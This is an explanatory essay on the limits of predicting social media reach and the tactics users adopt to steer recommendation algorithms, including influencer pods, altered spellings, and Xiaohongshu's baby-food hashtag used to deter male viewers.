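Forecasts of popularity can fail because the forecaster lacks information or because the outcome depends on chance. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate the two. They asked how well someone could predict the number of retweets a tweet would get if that person knew its author and its appeal exactly. The answer is again an R²:

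**R² = 1 − (average variance among tweets with the same author and appeal ÷ variance among all tweets)**

Suppose there are only two kinds of post, equally common. A coin toss decides whether a dull post gets 0 or 20 reshares, and whether an interesting one gets 20 or 40. The variance among all the posts is 200, and the variance within each kind is 100, so R² is 1 − 100/200, or 0.5. A forecaster who can always tell a dull post from an interesting one accounts for only half the variation, because the other half comes from the coin tosses.

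For their test on real data, Martin and colleagues used 852 million tweets from February 2015, all with links to popular English-language websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Models that used only the content had an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the author, such as follower count, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding how many retweets the author's earlier tweets had received raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 for tweets with complete information.

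Twitter didn't yet rank its feed at the time, so a secret ranking formula can't explain the half of the variation that the best model missed. Some of that half may come from weaknesses in the model. To find out how much a model without weaknesses would still miss, the researchers simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users. Everyone who received a post passed it on to each of their contacts with a fixed probability, and the forecaster knew both the author and that probability.

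When every post was equally contagious, R² was 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious posts spread very widely only some of the time. The forecaster still knew everything that could be known before each post went out, so the remaining 40% of the variation was due to chance.

In practice the forecaster would also have to estimate a post's appeal, and small errors in that estimate make the forecast much less accurate. In one set of simulations where all posts were equally contagious, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20% to 30%.

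The 0.48 from real tweets and the 0.60 from the simulation are not comparable enough to show that better information could improve predictions only by that small difference. The simulated network left out most of what makes people share things, and its limit on prediction accuracy changed a great deal with its settings. The comparison does make perfect prediction an unrealistic standard for judging a platform's openness.

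R² also gives a lot of weight to the rare posts that spread very widely. Fewer than 3% of the tweets in the data reached ten retweets, and a typical tweet from someone with about 100 followers got none. If the nurse had posted on Twitter in 2015 and predicted that hardly anyone would share her complaint, she would almost certainly have been right. But she couldn't have predicted which rare post would spread, and that post is the one most likely to reach her manager.

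More recent work on TikTok also leaves most of the variation in engagement unexplained. *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) reports a model that used an account's follower count, the video's age and a detailed description of its content to predict likes with an R² of 0.27 and shares with an R² of 0.16. The description contributed between 0.06 and 0.08 to these figures. The researchers tested the model on accounts it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't use the record of past success that helped most on Twitter. The lower figures therefore don't show that TikTok is less predictable than Twitter. The videos also came from brands and organizations, which may differ from people posting for themselves.

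Outside researchers find it hard to predict even one viewer's reaction to one video. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) predicted whether TikTok users would watch more than 10% of a recommended video. Analysing the video's content improved the predictions a little but left much of the users' behaviour unexplained. TikTok has far more data about its users than outside researchers do, so its own predictions are presumably better, but how much better isn't public.

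### Separating secrecy from chance

A platform could measure how much of an author's uncertainty comes from secrecy. Before a post goes out, the author and the platform would each forecast its audience, with the platform using everything it knows. If the platform did much better, the difference would show how much less accurate the author's forecast is without the platform's information, including viewers' histories that it couldn't fairly publish. The platform's own error would show how much uncertainty would remain even with full disclosure, at least until someone built a better model.

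Models also usually predict a post's final popularity much better when they use data on its early performance than when they use only what is known before it is posted. The nurse could watch the view count for an hour and delete her photo if it started to climb. But Martin and colleagues point out that these forecasts extrapolate from success that has already begun, so they give no guidance on what to post. They also come too late if her manager was among the first viewers.

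A platform could give users the odds of reaching a large audience before they post. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of Twitter that explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, yet its predictions were almost exactly right on average. If it predicted five retweets for each tweet in a group, the group averaged about five, although individual tweets could get none or fifty. From a similar forecast, the nurse might learn that one in 200 posts like hers reaches more than 10,000 people. She still wouldn't know whether hers would be one of them, but she could decide whether to take the risk.

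## How users change what they post

Users can't reliably predict who will see a post, but many still adjust their posts to suit the ranking system. They post at certain hours, ask questions to draw comments, avoid certain words or drop a subject. Much of the research on these habits dates from 2015 to 2022. Platforms have changed since then, so some of the tactics it describes are outdated, but users still find it just as hard to tell whether a tactic works.

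### Playing for reach on Instagram

Between September 2017 and January 2018, Cotter read discussions in closed Facebook groups where Instagram influencers and would-be influencers traded advice on which hashtags to use, when to post and how to get more likes and comments. Their follower counts ranged from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand. They largely agreed that Instagram showed a post to more people if it got a strong response, and that those people then added to the response.

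Influencers in Cotter's study disagreed about how to get their Instagram posts seen. Some believed that Instagram could recognise real relationships, so they answered every comment, commented on other people's posts and tried to take original photos. Others thought the system only counted signals, which they could manufacture, so they followed hundreds of accounts in the hope of being followed back, then unfollowed those that didn't respond. Cotter argues that both groups interpreted the same rules through ideas they already held, the first about authenticity and the second about entrepreneurship. The algorithm limited which tactics could work but did not determine which of them influencers used.

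Many influencers wanted proof, and one asked whether anyone in the group worked for Instagram or whether they were all repeating a myth. Some ran what they called A/B tests. In a real A/B test, a company splits its users at random and shows each half a different version at the same time. An influencer can't do that because Instagram picks the viewers. If she posts one photo at noon on Monday and another at six on Tuesday, and the second does better, the reason could be the hour, the day, the photo or luck.

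Asking for replies is another common tactic. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) cites earlier research in which creators added popular hashtags, such as #fyp on TikTok, and urged viewers to comment, believing that comments led the system to promote a post. X's August code gives that belief some support, because it weights predicted replies more heavily than predicted likes. A question at the end of the nurse's caption could therefore help her, but only with viewers the model predicts will reply.

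### Algorithmic gossip

YouTube vloggers worked out their tactics together. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) followed more than 30 British beauty vloggers online from 2015 to 2018, all with at least 10,000 subscribers. Bishop also interviewed ten beauty and lifestyle vloggers, most of whom made videos full time, and nine people who worked in the industry around them. Bishop uses the term "algorithmic gossip" for the theories and tactics that such people build and share to stay visible and keep their income steady.

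Some of the gossip was advice. When one vlogger worried in 2016 that she was putting quantity before quality, another reassured her that YouTube's algorithm rewarded people who uploaded 15 minutes of video a week. That advice might not suit X today, because X lowers the scores of an author's extra posts in each viewer's feed, though posting often still gives her more chances to be seen.

Other gossip was closer to research. A vlogger called Astrid described messaging friends after a bad week to ask whether theirs had been bad too. If so, she could suspect a change at YouTube. Otherwise, the problem was probably her own video. This comparison is crude but better than looking at one channel alone.

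In 2017 the American vlogger Rachel Levin asked her followers for screenshots of their subscription boxes, the page where YouTube listed new videos from channels they subscribed to. Vloggers suspected that YouTube had started leaving some videos out. She received 41 screenshots. They could show which subscribers had never received a video, which view counts don't reveal. The sample was skewed, though, because people who answer a vlogger's tweet are probably keen fans. If YouTube was hiding videos from less interested subscribers, the screenshots would understate the problem.

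Gossip also affected what vloggers made. Melanie, a popular vlogger, said she had started with beauty videos because she wanted to make whatever performed easily, although she had other passions. Astrid mostly talked about books but occasionally made a video about her room or the contents of her bag, because those videos got five times the views. Bishop treats this kind of talk as evidence of what YouTube values, and it may be, but beauty videos could also do well because more people want to watch them. Astrid can get the extra views without knowing which explanation is right, but a claim about YouTube's algorithm depends on the answer.

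Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, made a more serious complaint, that YouTube's recommendations kept linking white creators to one another. Bishop concedes that Victory couldn't prove this either, but argues that gossip was one of the few tools she had. YouTube's advice at the time was that videos would do well with the algorithm if audiences liked them, so anyone who suspected bias seemed to be blaming the algorithm for their own unpopular videos. The vloggers who had good experiences with the algorithm were often white and middle-class, but ten interviews are too few to show whether YouTube treated them differently.

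Not all vloggers had access to the gossip. Some private groups admitted only those with large followings. The Internet Creators Guild, a membership organisation, circulated a log of suspected platform changes, but membership cost between $75 and $500 a year, and one vlogger said she had been a student with no money when the guild started. Self-styled experts also sell theories of YouTube visibility. In *Algorithmic Experts* (2019), Bishop studied two American examples, Matthew Patrick and Matthew Gielen. People who make a living this way have good reason to sound more certain than the evidence allows.

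### Changing words to avoid suppression

Many people alter or replace certain words because they believe that the platform quietly reduces the reach of posts that contain them. They swap a letter for a number or a symbol, or use an agreed substitute, such as "unalive" for "kill". Influencers in Cotter's study varied their hashtags from post to post because they feared that pasting in the same list would get them shadowbanned, although they didn't all agree that shadowbans existed.

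Whether an altered spelling works depends on how the platform detects the subject. It should get past a fixed list of words until someone adds the new spelling. It is less likely to get past a model that reads the whole caption, because the surrounding words often make the meaning clear. A widely understood substitute is also easy for the platform to learn. The author can't tell which of these cases applies to her post, and if it does well with the altered word, it might have done just as well with the ordinary one.

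Altered words can also affect viewers. X's muted-word filter may not catch a new spelling, so someone who muted a word because the subject distresses her could still see the post. Someone who searches for the ordinary word could miss it.

### Answering hateful comments

Creators also have to decide how to handle abuse under their posts. If they think arguments help a post reach more people, they have a reason to reply to the abuse or leave it up. Shim and Jhaver tested whether creators believe this and whether the belief affects what they would do.

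Researchers surveyed 584 people who considered themselves content creators and had posted in the past month. Each person imagined getting about 100 comments on a post, of which about ten, all from strangers, subtly belittled their gender, race, religion or another part of their identity. The researchers avoided open slurs because platforms often remove those automatically. Participants then rated three responses, in random order, on scales from 1 to 7 for how much each would protect their emotional safety, how it would make them look, whether it would lead the algorithm to promote their content, and how likely they were to do it.

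| | Deleting | Replying | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional safety | 5.03 | 3.66 | 4.65 |
| Public image | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| Reach through the algorithm | 4.05 | 4.58 | 4.23 |
| Effort required | 3.21 | 4.70 | 3.43 |

The creators thought that replying was best for reach and deleting was worst. Their ratings for reach differed by only about half a point at most, compared with almost a point and a half for safety. They also leaned slightly towards thinking that inappropriate comments themselves help a post's reach. Their average rating was 4.58, where 4 meant no effect.

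Expected reach had no statistically significant link with whether creators said they would choose replying, deleting or ignoring, after the researchers accounted for expected safety, expected image, effort, gender and follower count. The link was closest to significance for replying (p = 0.085) and practically zero for the other two. Creators were more likely to choose a response if they expected it to bring them more safety or a better image.

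So a folk theory can be widespread and still have little influence on behaviour. But the creators were reacting to an imaginary post, and someone who lives on advertising income might act differently when a real one reaches a large audience. The study also compares people's ratings, so it can't rule out that changing a creator's beliefs about reach would change her choices. And it didn't check beliefs about the algorithm against any post's actual reach, so it can't show whether replying to abuse brings in viewers.

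### Coordinated engagement

Some users try to influence the recommendation algorithm as a group. After Instagram cracked down on bots that liked posts and followed accounts, influencers in Cotter's study turned to pods, private groups whose members like and comment on each other's new posts. Many pods set a minimum number of words for each comment so that the algorithm would count it as genuine. One member said pods had taken a lot of trial and error and several bans to get right, which suggests they didn't work reliably.

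Other groups try to help people they think the system disadvantages. TikTok users have organised to watch, like and comment on videos by Black creators and videos about books by marginalised authors. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. They also built a mathematical model, first released in 2025, to find out when such campaigns could work.

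The players are the users and a recommender. Each user has a true level of interest in every item, and chooses how much interest to show by watching, liking or commenting. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, so it learns about each user partly from everyone else. It can't learn everything, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the data. It shows each user the one item that seems best for them. A user's payoff is their true interest in that item.

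The strength of a pattern is called its singular value. In the simplest case, where *n* people each show interest *r* in one item and nothing else, it equals *r* × √*n*. Suppose 25 popular videos have 100 fans each, one niche video has four fans, and each fan has an interest of 5 in one video and none in the others. Each popular video has a strength of 5 × √100 = 50, and the niche video has a strength of 5 × √4 = 10. If the recommender discards every pattern with a strength of 20 or less, it retains no information about the niche fans' interests and shows them a popular video they don't care for.

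Now four fans of each popular video, 100 people in all, engage with the niche video at a level of 4. The weakest pattern in the data has a strength of about 39, so the recommender keeps all the patterns.

| | Everyone follows their own taste | 100 people boost the niche video |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest pattern | 10 | About 39 |
| Shown to fans of popular videos | Their favourite | Their favourite |
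| Shown to niche fans | A popular video | Their favourite |
| Users' total payoff | 12,500 | 12,520 |
| Total engagement | 12,520 | 12,920 |

The main theorem says that a boost is certain to work in this way if it meets two conditions. The boosters must show less interest in the niche item than any majority user has in their own favourite, or the recommender may start showing it to the wrong people. They must also satisfy

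**α² < min(σ², *c*η² + *v*) − η*A*√*n***

Here α is the cutoff (20 in the example), σ is the strength of the weakest popular pattern (50), *c* is the number of boosters (100) and η is the interest they show (4). The niche fans' squared ratings add up to *v* (100), *n* is the number of popular items (25), and *A* is the boosters' largest total interest in any one of those items (20). The right-hand side is 1,700 − 400 = 1,300, well above 400.

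The last term means it matters who takes part. If all 100 boosters were fans of the same popular video, *A* would be 500 and the condition would fail. In this example the boost would fail too, because the niche video would look like something those fans also watch. The boost would also fail if the original 100 boosters showed an interest of only 1, since the niche pattern would then have a strength of about 14.

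The campaign is a protest against the platform, but the platform gains from it. If the platform wants accurate recommendations, the campaign helps it make better ones. If it wants engagement, it gains even more, because the boosters have spent extra time on the app. In the example, users gain 20 points of payoff and the platform gains 400 points of engagement. Fedorova and colleagues conclude that a platform doesn't necessarily benefit from preventing such campaigns by design.

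The result depends on strong assumptions. In the main version, majority and minority tastes don't overlap, the niche fans like only one item, all the boosters show the same level of interest, and the recommender shows each person a single item. Appendices relax some of these assumptions. The boosters also need a rough idea of the recommender's cutoff and of other people's tastes, although the plan still works if they are slightly wrong. The model ignores the time boosting takes, which is the most obvious reason a campaign might die out. It also assumes the recommender doesn't react to the campaign, whereas a real platform might treat 100 strangers suddenly liking the same video as spam.

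Fedorova and colleagues trained a language model to recommend young-adult books from the records of about 85,000 users of Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They chose ten little-known authors as targets and altered the records as if 80% of the fans of popular books had added one of those authors' books to their shelves. They then gave the model four books, two that a reader had chosen and two by popular authors, and had it pick two. Random picks would include a target book half the time. Before the records were altered, the model recommended target books to between 7% and 58% of the readers who wanted them, depending on the author. Afterwards it did so for at least 90%, and its overall accuracy hardly fell.

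The effect is large, but each author had only 10 to 26 such readers in the test, and no real campaign is likely to recruit 80% of the mainstream audience. The researchers expect smaller campaigns to work too, but didn't test any. Even a successful campaign would give the author little control over who sees her work, because the boosters and the recommender bring the audience to her.

### When reach brings attackers

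All these tactics are meant to attract more viewers, but a larger audience isn't better for every author. DeVito's 2022 study of transfeminine TikTok creators (trans women and other trans people with a feminine identity) describes visibility as a trap. According to the summary in *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025), the creators knew that algorithmic promotion of their videos brought them opportunities but also exposed them to attack by anti-trans users.

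DeVito identified five folk theories among these creators. According to one, TikTok groups users in a way that helps communities form. According to another, it flattens people's identities, so they must show only a few socially acceptable traits to be accepted and treated well. A creator who believes both has a reason to post, since she may find supportive viewers, but also a reason to leave out much of who she is.

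Some attackers also try to influence the system by falsely reporting queer videos as inappropriate, hoping that TikTok will recommend them less. A creator who loses views therefore can't tell from her view count whether the cause is her own choices, other people's reports or something else.

Better tactics for getting reach wouldn't solve this problem, because the same recommendation can bring both wanted and unwanted viewers. Some women on Xiaohongshu have tried using hashtags to put off the unwanted ones, a different aim from that of most tactics described here.

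### Posting less, deleting and leaving

The surest way to keep a post from the wrong people is not to publish it. Deleting it later is less effective because that can't undo earlier views or remove screenshots. Both also keep the post from people the author wanted to reach.

Self-censorship is hard to study because an unwritten post leaves no record, and people can hold back for opposite reasons. A nurse might drop a complaint about her ward because she thinks the algorithm will bury it, or because she thinks it will show the complaint to her manager. If she posts a photo of coffee instead, observers see only the photo in both cases. One influencer in Cotter's study blamed the fear of being buried by the algorithm for the sameness of Instagram, where people kept posting "the same 5 unoriginal images".

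People also threaten to leave. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its time-ordered feed with one ranked by relevance, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the next five days. They sorted about 10,000 by hand and trained software to sort the rest. They call the report false because Twitter didn't make the reported change, although it did introduce a form of ranking that year.

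Of the tweets sorted by hand, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. Many simply expressed anger, but about one reaction in eight mentioned something specific that the user expected to lose, such as the ability to follow a match or an earthquake live. About 9% came from users who were resigned to the change because they thought it was inevitable, and some of them were looking for another platform.

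Only 23% of the tweets contained any theory of what the algorithm would do, and most of those theories were vague. Among resigned users who gave a theory, 30% expected a popularity contest, compared with 12% of everyone who gave one. That makes sense for people with few followers, who would have little reason to keep tweeting if only famous accounts would be seen.

The hashtag attracted people who were already upset, and the study didn't check whether users who tweeted about leaving actually left. But protest can sometimes achieve what changing one's own posts can't. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz recount that after an earlier revolt against its News Feed, Facebook apologised, backed down for a time and reworked the feed before relaunching it.

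### Why a tactic that seems to work proves little

A user who changes her posting habits and gets more views has some reason to think she has learned to control her reach. But she can't see how many views the same post would have gotten without the change, and reach varies so much that it might have done just as well.

Suppose 40 creators start posting at 6 p.m., and the hour makes no difference. Each post has an even chance of beating its creator's usual number of views. The chance that a creator's next three posts all do so is 1 in 8, so about five of the 40 will have an impressive run. Those five are the most likely to tell their friends about it, and the other 35 may decide they did something wrong. Creators can spread a useless tactic this way even when they report their results honestly.

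People also tend to change tactics after a run of poor results. If the nurse's last three posts did unusually badly, the next three will probably do better whatever she does, and she will credit the new tactic.

Even a tactic that works may not last. Instagram's action against bots made one set of advice obsolete, and the pods that replaced the bots depended on evading the next crackdown. Platforms also change their rules for reasons unrelated to users' tactics, as X did in July 2026. Other authors also copy tactics. Copying doesn't add places to a viewer's feed, so a tactic that helps the first few people to use it may help nobody once everyone does.

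Users can also get views without getting what they want. Melanie found a kind of video that performed well on YouTube, but it wasn't what she cared about most. Her success shows that she could respond to YouTube's incentives and that those incentives changed what she made.

The nurse could get better evidence by tossing a coin before each post to decide whether to end the caption with a question, then comparing the two sets of posts. That way, she couldn't save the questions for her best photos or try them only after a bad week. She would need a lot of posts, though, and X might change its rules before she had enough.

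## Using hashtags to keep out unwanted viewers on Xiaohongshu

In early 2023, many women on Xiaohongshu were adding the hashtag 宝宝辅食 ("baby supplemental food", the solids babies eat alongside milk) to selfies, make-up tutorials and shopping videos. Many of them had no children. They expected the ranking system to classify the posts as parenting advice and show them to people interested in feeding babies, few of whom would be men.

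Wan and colleagues call this hashtag re-appropriation, which means using a hashtag on posts unrelated to its literal meaning. People mostly use hashtags to gain viewers. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommendation systems, one Xiaohongshu user felt that the hashtag functions mainly helped creators drive traffic and did little for viewers. The women who borrowed the baby-food tag wanted to exclude one group of viewers without losing the others.

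### Where blocks and privacy settings fall short

Xiaohongshu began with mostly female users and then tried to attract men. According to The China Project's *To fend off creepy guys online* (2023), women made up 90% of its monthly users in January 2021, and an analysis put men's share at 30% by August of that year. The company promoted male creators and topics such as cars and fitness. It also advertised itself on Hupu, a sports site with mostly male users, as a place "full of beautiful ladies and free entertainment".

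Emma Fan, a 29-year-old wedding photographer who posts gym selfies, told The China Project that pick-up lines and remarks about her appearance used to dominate her inbox. She could block the men who sent them, but only one at a time and usually only after they had written. If 30% of Xiaohongshu's 209 million monthly users in 2024 were men, she would have had to block about 63 million accounts to keep them all out.

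Fan liked hearing from women she had never met who asked about her workouts. Limiting her posts to people she knew would have kept out male strangers, but it would have kept out these women too.

Reporting harassment didn't help much either. Huang (2025) reports in *Chinese women use hashtags like "baby food" to shield from sexist men* that users were still saying Xiaohongshu ignored their complaints, and that some wanted a button to "block all male users". Xiaohongshu did not respond to requests for comment. Such a button would let users block a whole group instead of individual accounts, but it would also block male friends, and its accuracy would depend on how well Xiaohongshu knows its users' genders.

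Wan and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic audience control. A block or a friends-only setting is static because it works from a fixed list of people. Re-appropriating a hashtag is dynamic because the user is trying to steer the recommendations. This can affect viewers the user has never heard of, but it can't exclude any of them for certain. If the nurse tagged her coffee photo as baby food, fewer football fans might see it, but her ward manager might still see it if she is a new mother who reads about weaning.

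### What a hashtag does inside the system

Xiaohongshu hasn't published its ranking code, but its engineers have described one way it finds posts to recommend. *NoteLLM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from a post a user has read and looks for similar ones. A language model converts each post's title, hashtags and text into a vector of 128 numbers, and posts with similar vectors count as related.

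The engineers used a week of clicks to teach the model which posts belong together. For any two posts, they counted the people who viewed one and then clicked the other, weighting each person by 1 divided by the number of posts that person had clicked. This kept people who click on many posts from distorting the result. Someone who clicked 10 posts added 0.1 to a pair's score, compared with 0.005 for someone who clicked 200.

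A baby-food tag could therefore make the model treat a selfie as more similar to recipe posts. It uses only text, and a selfie with a two-word caption provides little besides the tags. But other parts of the system may well analyse the picture, and posts usually have several tags. Posts in the engineers' test data averaged about 5.5 tags and 180 words of text. The women's theory was reasonable, but the tag was only a ranking signal, so it could change the odds of a man seeing a post but couldn't guarantee that he wouldn't.

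### How the tag spread

Fan discovered the tag in March 2023. Qin, a 19-year-old student, saw it on a video about a trendy restaurant and thought it was a cute way of calling oneself a baby. She grew more confused as it kept appearing in her feed, and in early April she asked about it under a stranger's selfie. A creator replied that it filtered out "creepy reply guys", and Qin started adding it to almost everything she posted. By the time The China Project reported on it that month, the tag had more than 2.5 billion views.

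According to Wan and colleagues, women first used the tag to block men, but its popularity attracted advertisers and people seeking attention, who added it to their own posts. Users came to feel that it no longer kept men away, and some switched to replacement tags. Fan had called the tag a "tentative fix" and said she was ready to move on to #BabyOutfits or even #BabyDiapers.

One of the interviewees, P12, put the tag on a holiday photo. It drew more than 20,000 views, mostly from men.

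Wan and colleagues collected posts between February and April 2024, about a year after Fan and Qin took up the tag, and interviewed 17 women and seven men that June and July. Of 3,311 posts with the tag, only 502 (15.2%) were about baby food. An AI classifier sorted the posts and was right about 94% of the time on a test set. Even if all its mistakes ran in the same direction, the true share of baby-food posts would be between 9% and 21%, so most of the tagged posts would still be about something else.

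Parents lost a useful tag. With 15% of its posts about feeding a baby, someone who opens 20 to look for a purée recipe will find about three on the subject. The China Project reported that parents seemed to have moved to another tag, #SolidFood. They had no say in this, and would need to move again if they had to share that tag with selfies too. The tactic is also awkward for fathers, since it depends on them not looking at baby food posts. The system should show those posts to a man who cooks for his daughter, so he may get the selfies as well.

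### Why the 2,809 posts aren't all shields

Some of the 2,809 posts were advertisements or bids for attention, and others may have been jokes, so not all of them were attempts to keep men out. *Girlhood Feminism as Soft Resistance* (2025) gives a better idea of how people later used the tag. Liang, Zhang and Ye took 3,000 top-ranked posts from October 2024 to March 2025 and removed baby-food tutorials and commercial posts, which left 1,580.

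In the largest group, 690 posts, adults wrote about their own food. They often called themselves babies and praised cream or bread in baby talk, which is close to what Qin first thought the tag meant. A woman who tags her lunch this way may be hiding the post from men, or she may just find the tag funny. The classifier Liang and colleagues used was right only 69% of the time, so the group's size is approximate.

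Some of the posts asked for help finding sisters and daughters whom traffickers had abducted decades earlier. One woman looking for her sister asked readers to share her post, so she was presumably using the tag to reach a large and sympathetic audience of women. Other posts offered cosmetics giveaways, even though the researchers had already removed posts they recognised as commercial.

Liang and colleagues interpret the tag as soft resistance, a way for women to withdraw from the roles of wife and mother without confronting anyone. Women in Huang's article also valued the solidarity, and one said that learning the tag's history had made her feel empowered. Women may have kept using the tag for these reasons even after it reportedly lost its effect on who saw a post, so its continued use is poor evidence that it still worked.

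### Whether it kept men away

Fan estimated that the tag had cut the number of creepy messages by nearly 80%. Qin had seen a decline too, though she wasn't sure the tag worked for everyone. P12 had the opposite experience. Wan and colleagues can't tell which of these reports is right, because the posts they collected included titles, text and tags but no information about viewers. They found from their counts that the tag's use had changed, but they relied on users' accounts for the claims that it kept men out and later stopped doing so.

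Several things could explain why Fan received fewer messages, even if her estimate is right. Fewer men may have seen her photos, as she believed. Fewer people overall may have seen them, because the system was sending them to parents who scrolled past. Fan also noticed more comments from women, though, which counts against this explanation. Or men may have seen the photos as often as before but written less, perhaps because some knew what the tag meant and took it as a request to stay away. In that case, the ranking system did not cause the drop.

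If Fan started using the hashtag after an unusually bad spell, things would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Journalists writing about a trick like this are also more likely to quote women it worked for.

To test this properly, researchers would need pairs of similar posts by the same women, and would add the baby-food tag to one post in each pair, chosen at random. The other post should get an equally popular tag on an unrelated subject, since any popular hashtag might change a post's audience. The researchers would then compare the share of men among the viewers and, separately, the number of hostile messages. If the baby-food tag reduced hostile messages without changing the share of men, the sign-on-a-door explanation would be more plausible than Fan's.

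### Why popularity may undo the tactic

The hashtag could keep unwanted viewers away from a selfie only while the recommendation system associated it with people who read about baby food. Each woman who put the hashtag on a selfie slightly weakened that association.

Suppose men make up 5% of the people who click on posts about baby food and 40% of those who click on selfies, and every post gets the same number of clicks. All the figures are invented except the 15%, which is the share of baby-food posts that Wan and colleagues found. The last row shows what happens if mostly women click on the tagged selfies.

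| | Posts about baby food | Selfies | Men among those who click on tagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few women use the tag | 99% | 1% | About 5% |
| Many use it, and men are 40% of those who click on selfies | 15% | 85% | About 35% |
| Many use it, and men are 10% of those who click on selfies | 15% | 85% | About 9% |

In the middle row, a system that learns from clicks would have little basis for hiding tagged posts from men. *NoteLLM* describes a method that learns from posts people click one after another, which suggests how this could happen. When most tagged posts are selfies, people click from one selfie to the next and seldom from a selfie to a recipe.

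The last row is more hopeful. If women are the ones clicking on tagged selfies, the tag may come to mean "posts that women like" and keep filtering out men even after it has lost its connection with babies. Whether the tactic survives popularity therefore depends on who the tag attracts, and advertisers and attention-seekers have an incentive to attract anyone they can.

Men can also learn what the tag is for, since Qin found out from a public reply that any man could have read. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* describes how Xiaohongshu users can collect a hashtag to follow new posts that carry it. A man who wanted to pester women could therefore use the tag to find those trying to avoid him. Keeping the trick within a small circle would have protected it for longer, but most of the women who needed it would never have heard of it. If women switch to a new tag, men can learn its purpose too,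 and each switch leaves out the women who haven't heard about it.

This tactic is more fragile than most ways of gaming a ranking system because it depends on a particular group of people not taking an interest, and it gets harder to keep secret as more people use it.

### The World Cup channel

On 11 June 2026, Xiaohongshu launched a channel for the football World Cup, which gave its users a new reason to think about male viewers. In *Making Sense of Audience Change*, Zhou and Zhou (2026) examined how users reacted. They collected 808 comments from eight busy threads about the World Cup and the arrival of male users, and kept the 262 that were relevant to their research questions.

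Many commenters assumed that the company wanted more men to sell advertising or prepare for a stock market listing. Women had been making similar complaints since at least 2023, but comments can't show what the company intended. Some people wanted Xiaohongshu to keep its female character, while one wrote that men could be "sisters" too if they didn't turn everything into a dispute about gender. A man who used the app for exam preparation said that in two years he had hardly come across the subject and had never felt excluded. Several people thought personalised feeds already kept men and women apart. If so, some women would have had little need for a baby-food tag.

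Zhou and Zhou then looked at whether people's explanations went with particular responses. Only 70 of the 262 comments gave both.

| What the comment treated as the cause | Technical response | Accepting newcomers or explaining norms | Blocking, reporting, confronting or excluding | Withdrawing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 38 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 41 |
| Male users or the community | 2 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 23 |
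| The platform or its commercial aims | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Technical responses included pressing "not interested", blocking certain words and relying on the feed to keep different groups apart. Nearly everyone who pointed to the algorithm gave a technical response, compared with two of the 23 who pointed to people.

The researchers measured the strength of this pattern with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, people would favour the same mix of responses whatever cause they named. At 1, each type of response would come only from people who named one particular cause. To calculate V, one first works out what the table would look like if cause and response had nothing to do with each other. Since 42 of the 70 comments gave a technical response, or 60%, about 25 of the 41 people who pointed to the algorithm should have done so. In fact 38 did. The chi-squared statistic, χ², squares each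 such gap, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results for the whole table. Then

**V = √(χ² ÷ (*n* × *m*))**

where *n* is the number of comments and *m* is one less than the number of causes or the number of responses, whichever is smaller. With three causes and four responses, *m* is 2. Here χ² comes to about 47.5, so V is √(47.5 ÷ 140), or 0.583.

That is a strong association. Zhou and Zhou randomly shuffled the responses among the comments 50,000 times, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced an association as strong. Leaving out any one of the eight threads still gave a V between 0.561 and 0.626, so no single thread accounts for the association.

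Part of the association may come from how people talk, though. Someone who complains of pressing "not interested" fifty times and still getting football has named a technical response and could hardly describe the problem without mentioning the recommendations, so the two labels overlap almost by definition. A second coder agreed closely with the first on a sample of 60 comments, which shows that others can apply the labels consistently but doesn't remove the overlap. The comments also can't show whether people choose a response because of what they blame, or the reverse. Since Zhou and Zhou chose busy threads and didn't try to guess anyone's gender, their figures don't describe what women on Xiaohongshu think.

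The women who used the baby-food tag fit the pattern in one respect, because although they were unhappy about the men who contacted them, they thought those men found them through the recommendation system and used the tag to influence whom it showed their posts to. Zhou and Zhou point out, however, that the World Cup commenters were mostly trying to fix what appeared in their own feeds. One commenter complained that requests for controls over tags or groups of users had gone unanswered.

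## What people who post can set, and what they can have explained

Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X don't let authors shut out a group of strangers either, except by age. They do offer two other kinds of tools. Audience settings, such as a private account or a block, keep certain viewers from seeing a post, however well it would have scored. Hashtags, captions and topic labels are ranking signals, which only change how likely a post is to reach someone. TikTok puts both kinds on one posting screen without telling the nurse that the viewing menu limits who can see the post, while the hashtag only affects who is likely to see it.

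### Settings that remove viewers

On Instagram, TikTok and X, users can make their whole account private, so that only followers they approve see their posts. YouTube users choose who can watch each video. Only people they invite can watch a private video. YouTube keeps unlisted videos out of search and recommendations, but anyone with the link can watch them. Instagram users can also share with a Close Friends list, and TikTok users can limit a video to followers they follow back.

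Users can also block one person, but how well this hides posts from them varies. In November 2024, X began letting blocked users read, but not reply to, the public posts of people who had blocked them. X's feed still filters out those posts, so the ward manager wouldn't come across the nurse's photo while scrolling, but she could still find it on the nurse's profile.

| Setting | Who can still get the post | What the author has to know |
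|---|---|---|
| Private account | Approved followers | Who each follower is |
| Friends or Close Friends | People on a list | Who belongs on the list |
| Block | Everyone else | Which account to exclude |
| Unlisted YouTube video | Anyone with the link | Whom to send it to |
| Adults only (TikTok, YouTube) | Adults, judging by the age on the account | Nothing about individuals |

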